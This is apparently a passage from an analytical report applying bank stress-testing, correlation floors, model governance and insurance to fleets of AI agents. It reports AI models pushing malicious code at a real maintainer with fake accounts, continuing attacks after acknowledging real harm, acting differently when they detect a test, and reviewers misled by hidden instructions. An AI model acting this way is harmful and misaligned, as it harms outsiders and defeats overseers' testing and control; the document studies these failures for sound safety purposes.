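Unlike house prices, attackers adapt to exploit weak points in a model, so past attack rates do not limit how high future rates could be. Nagaraj and Lee suggest judging an attack by the resources it would take rather than by how often it has happened. An attack that takes few resources belongs in the estimate even if nobody has tried it. They also warn that a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

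Nagaraj and Lee recommend assumed values and sensitivity analysis over a single best estimate, which seems right. A stressed estimate can show that a particular attack would take down 60 percent of today's fleet, and that is a good reason to fix the flaw the attack exploits. But the estimate cannot show how bad the worst day in 20 will be.

### Prescribing a correlation

Like the Basel Committee, an operator could prescribe a correlation instead of estimating it, by setting a floor and refusing to assume anything lower.

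Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question, each is wrong 5 percent of the time, and the operator takes the majority answer. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong 0.725 percent of the time. In the all-or-nothing model of Liu and colleagues, where the agents share one outcome with probability ρ, the error rate of the vote is

ρ × 5% + (1 − ρ) × 0.725%

| Correlation ρ | Majority wrong | All three wrong | At least one wrong |
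|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.725% | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 0.5 | 2.86% | 2.51% | 9.6% |
| 0.625 | 3.40% | 3.13% | 8.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, the vote makes about four times as many errors as it would if the agents were independent. Adding agents barely helps, because the error rate cannot fall below ρ × 5 percent, or 2.5 percent. Basel's high-correlation scenario would raise a prescribed correlation of 0.5 to 0.625.

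The last column shows why a floor alone is not always cautious. If three agents handle successive steps of a task and all must be right, a higher correlation makes the system look safer. The operator should therefore worry about low correlation, as should a bank with hedged positions. Running both a high and a low correlation scenario makes sense for agents too.

But even for three agents, the correlation does not determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose 9.5 percent of questions are hard. Each agent is wrong on 52.5 percent of the hard questions, independently of the others, and no agent is wrong on the rest. Each agent is again wrong 5 percent of the time overall, and the correlation between two agents is again 0.5. Yet the majority is now wrong 5.1 percent of the time, slightly more often than a single agent. Prescribing a correlation therefore guards against a wrong estimate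 of it, but the model of how the agents fail together can still be wrong.

### An error in "The Six Sigma Agent"

Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, are far more optimistic about voting. Their system splits a task into small steps, has several models answer each step and takes the majority answer. They report reaching their goal of 3.4 errors per million steps, the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, with up to 13 agents that are each wrong 5 percent of the time.

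Patel and colleagues account for correlation with the formula from the voting example, replacing 0.725 percent with the independent error rate for the larger group. They state that 11 agents could have a correlation of about 0.99 and still meet the standard. But at 0.99 their formula gives an error rate of 4.95 percent, or 49,500 errors per million.

The conflict comes from a slip in the algebra. Let T be the target, p the error rate of one agent and P the error rate of the vote if the agents are independent. The highest tolerable correlation is

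ρ = (T − P) / (p − P)

The formula in Patel and colleagues has p − T in the numerator instead of T − P, so it gives one minus the right answer. With 11 agents, no correlation is low enough, because even independent agents would make 5.8 errors per million. With 13 agents, the highest acceptable correlation is about 0.00005.

The lowest correlation they report, for models from different families, is 0.08. Their formula then gives about 4,000 errors per million, which is more than a thousand times the target but would still be a twelvefold improvement on a single agent. An appendix explains that the error figures, including the reported 3.4 per million, follow from the binomial formula, which assumes independence, so they are not evidence that the system does better.

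Choosing a correlation floor is also difficult because measured correlations differ widely. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.42 for one model at a fixed setting, while Bhardwaj and colleagues measured 0.92 for two copies in a handoff. A floor of 0.5 would be strict by the first measurement but far too low by the second.

### When every model fails

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured joint failure directly by giving the same questions to as many as 67 models from 21 providers and counting how often all of them were wrong. Chen calls the result a "co-failure ceiling", because a system that picks one of its models' answers must be wrong whenever all of them are. If all the models are wrong on 5 percent of questions, neither voting nor a perfect method of choosing among them can exceed 95 percent accuracy.

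| Test | Questions | Best model wrong | All models wrong | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500), 67 models | 330 | 16.4% | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Competitive programming, 18 models | 63 | 17.5% | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice, 52 models | 130 | 15.4% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Science, free response | 79 | about 23% | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

On the mathematics questions, Chen then tried to predict the 5.2 percent from the correlations between pairs of AI models. A statistical model with one common factor, like the one behind the Basel lending formula, predicted 2.1 percent. Using a separate correlation for every pair raised the prediction only to 2.3 percent. A different statistical model, in which extreme outcomes cluster more, predicted 2.6 percent. The one-factor model was accurate for two AI models but underestimated by more as the group grew.

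This is probably because all the models fail on the same few questions, which act like a common shock. Comparing models in pairs reveals little about such questions because most errors that two models share come from ordinary difficulty. Chen also proves that with three or more models, the pairwise correlations cannot determine how often all of them fail.

The Basel formula requires the correlation between hidden variables such as asset values, which is higher than the correlation between the failures themselves. For the study's mathematics questions, the first correlation averaged 0.78 and the second 0.53. Putting 0.53 into the formula gave a predicted joint failure rate of 0.16 percent, which made the true rate look 32 times as high as predicted instead of 2.5 times. Chen mistakenly used the correlation between failures in an earlier version of the analysis.

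The measured rates are uncertain, partly because they come from few questions: 17 for the 5.2 percent and five for the 7.9 percent. A wrong answer key, or a grading program that rejects a correct answer because of its format, would also make every model fail at once. The best model's score of 83.6 percent on MATH-500 may be a sign of such a problem, since leading models were already scoring above 95 percent on that benchmark in early 2025. Chen corrected one serious grading fault, which had changed one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points.

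In the science results, joint failure depended on whether the models had answer options. With multiple choice, at least one of 52 models was right on each question, which is unsurprising because models can guess. When Chen removed the options, every model failed on the same 10 of the 79 questions. Some of these joint failures may not be real, because some questions may be ambiguous without their options and the five judges were AI models that could share errors. Still, agents rarely choose from four prepared answers, so the free-response result is closer to their work.

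Chen also found some support for mixing models. Repeated answers from the best model had an error correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. In votes of three, the different models beat the repeated answers by an average of 2.7 percentage points. But when Chen combined models of unequal quality on a hard set of questions, the vote was on average 10 points worse than the best model alone.

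### Limits that need no correlation

Some limits on joint failure hold regardless of the size or form of the correlation. The simplest is that the members of a group cannot all fail more often than the most reliable member fails. The best of the 67 models got 16.4 percent of the mathematics questions wrong, so all 67 could be wrong together on at most 16.4 percent. They were all wrong on 5.2 percent, whereas independent errors would have implied practically zero.

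A similar limit applies when only part of a fleet fails together. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 agents, which averages ten failures a day, at least 500 agents can fail on no more than 2 percent of days, or those days alone would push the average above ten. In general, the chance that at least a share s of the fleet fails is at most the average failure rate divided by s. For the three voting agents, the majority's error rate is therefore at most 7.5 percent, which is above both the 2.86 and the 5.1 percent.

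These limits depend on accurate estimates of each agent's failure rate. Suppose an agent fails on 0.01 percent of ordinary days, and a shock that takes down the whole fleet comes on one day in 1,000. If the logs contain no shock, the calculated limit on the daily chance of losing half the fleet would be 0.02 percent, but the true chance is 0.1 percent. The more reliable the agents are on ordinary days, the more the limit depends on shocks that the logs may not contain.

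An operator can also count joint failures directly. If the true chance of a joint failure is q, the probability of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. This probability is 5 percent when q is about 3/n, so 3/n is the approximate 95 percent upper limit on q when no joint failures are seen. For the 130 multiple-choice science questions, the limit is 2.3 percent. Chen uses a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider, and reports 3 percent.

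A year in which the fleet never loses half its agents on one day therefore puts an upper limit of 0.8 percent on the daily chance of such a loss, or about three such days a year. That is tighter than the 2 percent limit from the individual failure rates. To show that the chance is below one in 1,000, however, the operator would need about 3,000 days, or more than eight years, with no such loss. Running more agents does not reduce the number of days needed, because 1,000 agents on one day still count as one trial of the fleet.

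Laboratory tests are faster. An operator could expose the fleet to 3,000 different triggers in a few days and, if it never lost half its agents, put the upper limit on the chance of such a loss at 0.1 percent per trigger. But that limit holds only for triggers drawn at random from the same source as the test, so it does not cover an attacker who searches for a single trigger that works.

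## Stress tests applied to AI fleets

An operator can run a stress test by exposing many copies of an agent to the same trigger, just as a bank tests its holdings against a recession scenario. To estimate the harm to a whole fleet, the test also has to reproduce the agents' real configurations and their interactions.

### What a fleet stress test would contain

A workable design, borrowing from the bank tests, has six steps:

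1. Define failure, and decide how many simultaneous failures the company could cope with.
2. Choose a trigger that the agents share.
3. Copy the fleet as it really runs, with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and stored memory, and in the same proportions. Simulate outside services so that a failure hurts nobody.
4. Run each configuration many times with the trigger and many times without it.
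5. Repeat the runs with the agents able to communicate as they do at work. Any change in the number of failures comes from contagion or from agents responding to each other.
6. Count the failures in each run and convert them into harm.

Some triggers are easier to prepare than others. When a model update already exists, the operator can check it for faults by running the old and new versions on the same tasks before switching. To prepare for faults in future updates, the operator can damage the current agents on purpose, for example by swapping in a weaker model. For a poisoned dependency (widely used outside software in which someone has hidden harmful code), the operator can use a harmless marker in place of the harmful code. A misleading input is the easiest to prepare, because it takes only one false statement in a document that every agent reads.

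A search for failures can miss some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems. The search, which relied on AI agents, missed a batch of relevant records and so missed one of the four incidents Anthropic eventually found. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review 9.2 million of them.

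### A fleet of coding agents

Suppose a company runs 1,000 coding agents, each looking after one software project. The trigger is a poisoned new version of a popular piece of outside software, and an agent fails if it puts that version into a live product. With illustrative figures, the test might give these results:

| Configuration | Agents | Share that fail | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can install any version | 600 | 70% | 420 |
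| Can install only approved versions | 300 | 5% | 15 |
| Cannot install software | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | 43.5% | 435 |

If the agents act independently once the trigger arrives, the number of failures has a standard deviation of about 12, so nearly every run should end with 400 to 470 failures. A much wider spread would mean that the agents share something besides the trigger, or that they influence each other.

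Suppose staff can repair 100 projects a day, and a failure costs $10,000 if they fix it the same day and $50,000 if they fix it later. If all 435 failures happen on one day, they cost $17.75 million. If they happen one or two at a time over a year, they cost $4.35 million. About three-quarters of the cost comes from the timing, which an average failure rate does not measure.

Contact between agents could raise or lower the total. One agent's warning might save hundreds of projects, or one agent's bad advice might persuade more careful agents to approve the new version. The operator can also test a remedy before paying for it. If all 900 agents that install software were limited to approved versions and 5 percent still failed, the 45 failures would cost $450,000.

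### The advantage over banking

Bank supervisors use past recessions to estimate how borrowers respond to unemployment, but house prices, interest rates and lending standards were changing at the same time. Supervisors can't rerun a recession with the same borrowers to separate these effects. An operator of AI agents can rerun a test, changing one thing and holding everything else constant, and can test shocks that have never happened. A thousand reruns would measure the 70 percent failure rate in the example to within about three percentage points.

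The test's precision applies only to the trigger the operator chose. A different poisoned package might compromise 5 percent of the same agents, or 95 percent. The operator also has to rerun the test whenever the model changes.

### The UK institute's replays

The closest thing yet to a fleet stress test comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, one of its agents, running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

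The original test already gave a rough failure rate. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the same challenge with several models. In ten of those runs, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent, compared with one of the 79 runs with other models. Internet access was on and the usual safeguards against hacking were off, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

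In October AISI published its replays in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The replays started from the record of the attack, at the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. When such a record gets too long, the agent's software condenses it into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, or that the internet connection was real. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator supplied the outside world's replies. Separately, they asked the model about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

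With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules of the task. But it kept attacking in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the six other models in this experiment, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause real harm.

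Most of these models' answers about what they would do were a poor guide to what they did, so an operator can't replace a stress test with a questionnaire.

These rates cannot be compared with the 21 percent from the original test, because the replays began moments before an attack and so leave out the runs in which the model never reached that point. An operator needs fleet tests that start from a dangerous moment, to measure whether agents stop, and tests that start from the beginning of a task, to measure how many agents reach such a moment at all.

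To find out how common the behavior was, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a clear statement of which target was allowed. They counted how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Stated that its tools' results were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
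| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. When Opus 5.5 held back, its written reasoning mostly cited the rules or the potential harm, while GPT-5.5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 mostly cited practical obstacles. An operator who gave wider permissions to a fleet running one of those three models could remove the same obstacle for many agents on the same day.

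The average over 100 scenarios doesn't show how much the attack rate varies between them, which matters most for joint failure. A rate of 60 percent could mean that Mythos 5 attacks 60 percent of the time in every scenario, or that it always attacks in 60 scenarios and never in the other 40. If 1,000 copies all met one scenario picked at random, about 600 would attack in the first case, and either all or none would in the second. The rate of 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 implies that the researchers ran scenarios more than once, so their data could probably show which case is closer to the truth. A fleet stress test should report the failure rate for each scenario separately.

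The replays also differ from a full fleet test because each copy worked alone. They show how often copies fail in the same situation, but not whether some would have talked the others into or out of an attack, as agents did in OpenAI's incident the same month.

### When a model recognizes the test

The main weakness of the method is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. GPT-6 Astra's outputs stated so often that its surroundings were fake that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of the replays. Realistic surroundings are hard to build. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent in an isolated test system had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member, despite precautions.

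An agent that recognizes a test can bias the result in either direction. If it concludes that its targets are simulated, it may attack more readily than it would in real life, so the test overestimates the danger. If it suspects that someone is checking its conduct, it may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates the danger.

The second kind of bias makes it hard to judge how much newer models have improved. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, so AISI could not tell how much of the improvement was real. AISI and Anthropic disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). AISI had the same problem in April, when it tested whether models would sabotage safety research and could not rule out that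 knowing about the test changed their behavior.

Suppose that in 1,000 runs an agent recognizes the test 800 times and never fails in those runs, but fails in 10 of the other 200. The overall failure rate is 1 percent, but it is 5 percent in the runs the agent took to be real. An operator could report the 5 percent rate if there were a reliable way to tell in which runs the agent recognized the test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a conduct test in only 2 percent of its written reasoning, but when the researchers asked afterwards what the test was for, it identified that purpose 45 percent of the time. Either the model often recognizes the test without writing that down, or the question itself prompts the answer.

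Banks adapt to tests too, but a supervisor can limit this by recording their portfolios before publishing the scenario. That precaution doesn't work with agents, because the test itself contains clues that it is a test, and the agent reads them during the test. Rerunning the test doesn't help either, because every copy sees the same clues, and the result can be wrong even if a thousand runs make it very precise.

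Using an operator's own records probably helps more, because a replay that starts from a real day's work should contain fewer clues that it is a test than an invented scenario would. The operator can also check whether agents handle routine tasks the same way in the test as in live use, although a match would not prove that they behave the same way under stress.

Models also make the opposite mistake of taking a real situation for a test. In the four incidents that Anthropic investigated, a testing partner had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In AISI's incident, Mythos 5 described real people as part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its arguments for this were often invalid, and that the invalid ones were always arguments for carrying on. They recommend treating bad behavior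 in a test as important evidence even if the model states that nothing around it is real. I would also use an agent's belief that its surroundings are artificial as a trigger, because if something in a company's systems looks artificial to one agent, it probably will to the rest of the fleet.

### Checking the test with a simpler estimate

Bank supervisors compare detailed projections with a simple top-down model such as CLASS. Nagaraj and Lee propose the same pairing for fleets.

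Their detailed measure, the "containment-mismatch index", works from the bottom up. For each agent and each type of reversible harm, it is

M = (share of exposure active × reach) − (share of controls working × capacity)

Reach is the most harm the agent could do, and capacity is the harm that controls could prevent or undo in time. In the coding example, the agents could damage at most 900 projects, and staff can repair 100 a day. If 1 percent of the exposure is active on an ordinary day, the index for the fleet is 9 − 100, or −91, so staff could repair 91 more projects that day. The poisoned dependency exposes 435 projects. If overloaded staff can repair only 60, the index is +375. Nagaraj and Lee take the expected shortfall of the index over many possible states of stress. For irreversible harm, which repairs cannot offset, they set a maximum probability instead.

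The top-down measure predicts the fleet's risk from a few observable quantities, including how common attacks are, how much of the fleet relies on the same models and tools, how many steps agents take between human checks, and how long ago the model was last validated. The operator would fit the measure to records of past incidents.

Theorem 2.13 concerns the gap between the two. If R is the bottom-up risk and x the observable quantities, the best possible top-down prediction is the average of R for each value of x, and

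Var(R) = Var(E[R | x]) + E[Var(R | x)]

The last term is the variation that the top-down prediction misses. The two measures always agree only if this term is zero, which means that the observable quantities fully determine R. Suppose the variance of R is 100, of which the observable quantities explain 60, a hidden shared credential 36 and pure chance 4. The last term is then 40, which gives the operator reason to look for something missing from the list.

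Nagaraj and Lee write that a divergence "is not noise but a measurement of the unmodelled channel". That is too strong, since their own formula for the divergence includes a noise term. Agents have another advantage over borrowers because they can be rerun in the same situation. If the noise comes from chance in the agents' behavior, averaging 100 reruns of each situation cuts it from 4 to 0.04, while the 36 from the shared credential remains.

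Two other problems are harder to fix. The theorem assumes the best possible prediction, which an operator with one or two fleet-wide incidents on record can't come close to, so a gap may reflect only a poor fit. The two measures can also agree perfectly and both be wrong if the bottom-up index omits the shared credential too. Nagaraj and Lee add that the gap is harder to interpret when agents respond to each other, because influence between agents can look much like a hidden common cause.

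### Working backward from failure

A reverse stress test doesn't require analysts to pick the right trigger in advance. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this makes it especially suitable for agents, because analysts usually can't list the dangerous scenarios. The AISI incident supports their argument. The institute had set out to measure hacking skill, and learned of the attack on outsiders only when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems.

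In the coding example, the company is in trouble once more than 100 projects fail in a day. If a is the failure rate among the 600 unrestricted agents and b the rate among the 300 restricted ones, the boundary is

600a + 300b = 100

So a trigger that affects one in six of the unrestricted agents is enough, even if it affects no others. The operator then looks for anything that could affect that many, starting with what those 600 agents have in common, such as a supplier, a prompt or a password. AI can do much of this search. AISI generated its 100 scenarios automatically and used Claude Opus 5 to run the simulations.

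A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, since an attacker may search harder or have a better idea.

### What the Bank of England plans to test

Financial authorities are planning tests that involve AI, but most are not tests of agents. In April 2026 Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected a parliamentary committee's criticism that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance (Breeden (2026), *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). The Bank's July financial stability report gave more prominence to AI-assisted cyberattacks and confirmed a coming consultation on how firms manage cyber and technology risk, according to the banking trade body UK Finance (2026). By October the Bank was considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Claims Journal (2026), *Bank of England Considers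 Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*).

The Bank of England will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, which examines how financial firms would respond to sophisticated cyberattacks and the disruption they cause. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) also describes preparations for an exercise in which financial authorities practice coordinating their response to several cyber incidents at once.

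A resilience test starts from a given shock, such as an attack that has stopped a bank's payments, and examines whether the bank can restore them in time. A fleet stress test measures how large a shock the agents themselves could cause. A bank could do well on the resilience test because its staff can replace 100 failed agents in a day, and still not know that one bad update would disable 600.

The November report addresses joint failure more directly in its discussion of markets. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that many AI agents reacting to similar information, or dealing with each other across firms, could amplify volatility and shortages of cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

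The Bank of England could adapt its system-wide exploratory scenario to AI fleets. Where agents make a firm's decisions, the firm could run them through the scenario instead of describing what they would do. The Bank could then use the resulting trades as the starting point for the next round. The agents would have to treat the invented crisis as real, which is harder to achieve if they can look up the day's actual prices.

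## Model governance, buffers and exposure limits applied to AI fleets

A stress test might show an operator that one poisoned package would disable 435 of its 1,000 coding agents. A bank with a similar result could tighten control of its models, hold more capital or cut its exposure. Each measure has some counterpart for a fleet of agents.

### A register of shared dependencies

SR 11-7 and its 2026 replacement both recommend an inventory of models. Nagaraj and Lee propose a similar register for agents. Each entry would record how many steps the agent takes between human checks, how much of its damage the operator could undo, and how much it can reach. It would also list the model, prompts, tools and credentials that the agent shares with others.

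The list of shared items matters most for limiting joint failure. If 250 agents deploy code with the same password, the operator should be able to look up that password and find all 250 agents that used it before a thief finds them.

A register of AI agents is hard to keep accurate. *Recursive Governance* (2026) points out that bank inventories rely on staff knowing a model's inputs and outputs when they register it. An agent's behavior also depends on the documents it retrieves, the tools it calls and the other agents it delegates to, any of which can change the next day. American Banker warns that employees also use unregistered AI, such as browser extensions and personal accounts. TechInformed reports that the security company Netskope found 47 percent of generative AI users still use personal apps for work, down from 78 percent a year earlier.

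### Validation, monitoring and model updates

For validation, Nagaraj and Lee recommend a red team, a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses. The team should be independent of the staff who deploy the agents and have the authority to block a deployment. It should also look for attacks that take little effort and work on many agents, because a real attacker is more likely to use those than the most extreme attack imaginable.

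Banks are starting to use agents to validate other models. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026) proposes that they keep a working validation process that uses no language model. This process serves as a fallback and as a fair baseline for evaluating the agents, which otherwise get credit for improvements that come from ordinary automated tests. The fallback is especially valuable if the validating agents run on the same model as the fleet, because a bad update could disable both.

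The operator estimates how often the agents take harmful actions, how much of the damage staff can undo, and how far it reaches. Monitoring compares these estimates with what the agents actually do. A new kind of attack is a reason to redo the estimates even if it hasn't yet hit the fleet.

Nagaraj and Lee treat a new version of the shared model as a reason to revalidate the whole fleet, because it can change every agent's behavior at once. The operator has to test each configuration, of which the coding fleet has three, but not each agent. Model developers commonly sell access to dated versions, so an operator can stay on the old one while it tests the new one. It can't delay the switch indefinitely, because developers eventually retire old versions.

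### Can a copy of the model check the work?

A large fleet produces more work than people can read. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should take over code review, and that several should have to agree before a change goes through. It accepts that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw it tends to write, and that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) warns that a reviewer with the same blind spots as the coding agent catches almost none of the flaws that the agent missed. Using a reviewer from another company may not solve the problem. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), ten models each reviewed 2,180 pieces of code that the ten models had written, and half of the code was wrong. The lenient reviewers accepted 77 to 95 percent of the wrong code, and the strict ones rejected 41 to 58 percent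 of the correct code. Each model's acceptance rate was at most 15 percentage points higher for correct code than for wrong code. The reviewers might have done better if they could have compared the code with a written specification or a test that a person wrote.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors among AI judges that choose the better of two answers. They convert the average error correlation ρ among n judges into an effective number of independent judges, n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. These are some of their results on 400 general questions:

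| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The three leading models from different companies have the most correlated errors, yet their majority vote is the most accurate. An operator who chose judges only for low correlation would therefore get a worse panel. But on 300 questions about safety, the same three models averaged 71 percent accuracy, while their majority vote was right only 68 percent of the time.

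Judges can also favor models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of older open models. Judges gave answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support than the other judges gave the same answers, although no judge saw its own answers. Kim and colleagues found that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when the judge would have made the same mistake, which inflates the scores of models from the same company in particular.

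A reviewer on the same model may still be useful. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (2025) proposes a verifier that runs on the agent's own model and criticizes each risky action before the agent takes it. This can work because a model may identify an action as dangerous when asked about it and still take that action. Claude Mythos 5 did so in the replays of the UK incident.

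A reviewer that is a copy of the agents' model can therefore catch actions that the model can identify as wrong. It is much less likely to catch other errors, and if 1,000 agents accept a false document, 1,000 such reviewers probably will too. The copy is a useful filter but a poor source of effective challenge. An operator can test the filter by planting known errors in the agents' work and counting how many the reviewer finds.

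### The argument against capital

A dollar of bank capital absorbs a dollar of loss wherever in the bank the loss arises. Nagaraj and Lee argue that nothing can do the same for agents. One session can leak customer records, misdirect a payment and break a regulation, and Nagaraj and Lee see no defensible way to measure these harms in a common unit. The protections are not interchangeable either, since spare reviewers cannot restore a deleted database and no reserve can retrieve leaked data.

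Instead of calculating capital, they calculate how much of each control an operator needs. If every unit of a control multiplies the remaining harm by e^(−λ), cutting harm from H to a tolerable level B takes

(1/λ) × ln(H/B)

units. With λ = 0.7, each unit roughly halves the harm, so it takes three units to get from $80,000 to $10,000.

Nagaraj and Lee give a test of whether anything short of prevention can be enough for irreversible harm. Suppose an action that costs at least $50,000 occurs in 0.59 percent of sessions. Those sessions make up 59 percent of the worst 1 percent, so expected shortfall at 99 percent is at least 0.59 × $50,000, or about $30,000. An operator who tolerates an expected shortfall of only $2,500 has to prevent the action. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the test is weaker if reviewers can sometimes stop the action in time, but in this example reviewers would have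 to stop about 92 percent of such actions to meet the operator's limit.

Financial buffers can still be useful, even though the argument for prevention is strong, because money can repair some of the harm that irreversible actions cause. In the case of an irrevocable payment, one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, the operator can compensate the victim. Courts estimate compensation for injuries and leaked data, however roughly, and banks already hold capital against losses from failed systems and lawsuits. Money is no substitute for prevention when somebody could die, or when the damage could exceed everything the operator owns.

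### A reserve as a price

A mandatory reserve could also make operators pay for shared exposure. In the earlier example of a fleet of 1,000 agents with a common shock on one day in 1,000, expected shortfall at 99.9 percent is 1,000 failures. If each failure costs $10,000, the reserve would be $10 million, compared with $220,000 if the agents failed independently.

If the operator splits the fleet into halves that share nothing, each half has its own shock on one day in 1,000. The fleet still averages ten failures a day, but the reserve drops to about $5 million, which gives the operator a reason to pay for the separation.

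The operator could also save just as much by leaving the fleet unchanged and claiming that the shock comes on one day in 2,000. Nobody could disprove this from a few years of logs. A regulator would therefore have to prescribe the frequency of the shock, much as the Basel Committee prescribes correlations.

### How insurers treated correlated losses

Insurance normally puts a price on risk, but it depends on claims not all arriving together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of losing $1 million. It pays $1 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, $5 million covers the claims in more than 999 years out of 1,000. If all the clients use one model and fail together, the insurer needs $1 billion.

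Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same point about real losses. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the insurance industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's malfunctioning agent, but not a failure at a supplier that causes a thousand losses at once.

In late 2025 large insurers began asking US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. The Decoder reported that WR Berkley proposed to exclude any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form. AIG also proposed exclusions but told regulators it had "no plans to implement" them immediately. In January 2026 a new standard form let insurers exclude injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies. PYMNTS expected many insurers to add such exclusions at renewal, and reported moves to cap AI losses in cyber policies as well (*Big Insurance Backs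 Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*).

Many older insurance policies neither include nor exclude AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, found that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to agents may come from such policies (reported by Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). The report also describes a scenario, not a forecast, with about $100 billion of direct losses. AIUC sells insurance for agents, so it gains if companies decide that their ordinary policies are inadequate.

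Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*. They regard dependence on a few foundation models as the clearest new problem for insurers, because one failure could produce claims at many insurers at once. Reinsurers, which insure insurers, usually spread their risk across industries and countries. Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that a flaw in a widely used model could cause losses across industries and countries, so spreading risk this way would help less.

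Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink*, apparently from 2025, reports that two leading firms that model cyber catastrophes did not consider AI a single point of failure, because too few companies depended on it for enough of their revenue. That argument weakens as adoption grows. The firms did expect AI to make ordinary attacks more frequent and more severe.

Munich Re and Greenlight Re insure losses from errors by AI screening tools, according to Insurance Business' *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. AIUC combines insurance with audits and certification to reward safer agents (Fortune, 2025). To account for joint failure, the premium would also have to depend on what an agent has in common with the agents of the insurer's other clients, such as the underlying model. A careful company that uses a popular model may add more to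 the insurer's losses in its worst year than a careless company that uses an obscure one.

Liability could make developers pay for flaws in a shared model, but contracts often prevent this. American Banker reports that suppliers cap their liability at 12 months of fees, while courts hold the company that deploys the AI responsible. If the owner of the coding fleet pays $500,000 a year for its model and a bad update causes the $17.75 million loss from the earlier example, the owner recovers less than 3 percent of the loss. The developer is best placed to prevent the bad update but has little money at stake.

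*Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests other ways to cover the largest losses, including a mutual insurer for frontier developers, catastrophe bonds and government backstops. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal backstop modeled on the Price-Anderson Act, under which US nuclear operators buy private insurance and share the cost of accidents that exceed it. Sharing large losses would give developers a reason to watch each other's safety. A free government guarantee would weaken that incentive, because taxpayers would carry the shared exposure and the developers who create it would pay nothing.

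### Limits that need little knowledge of correlation

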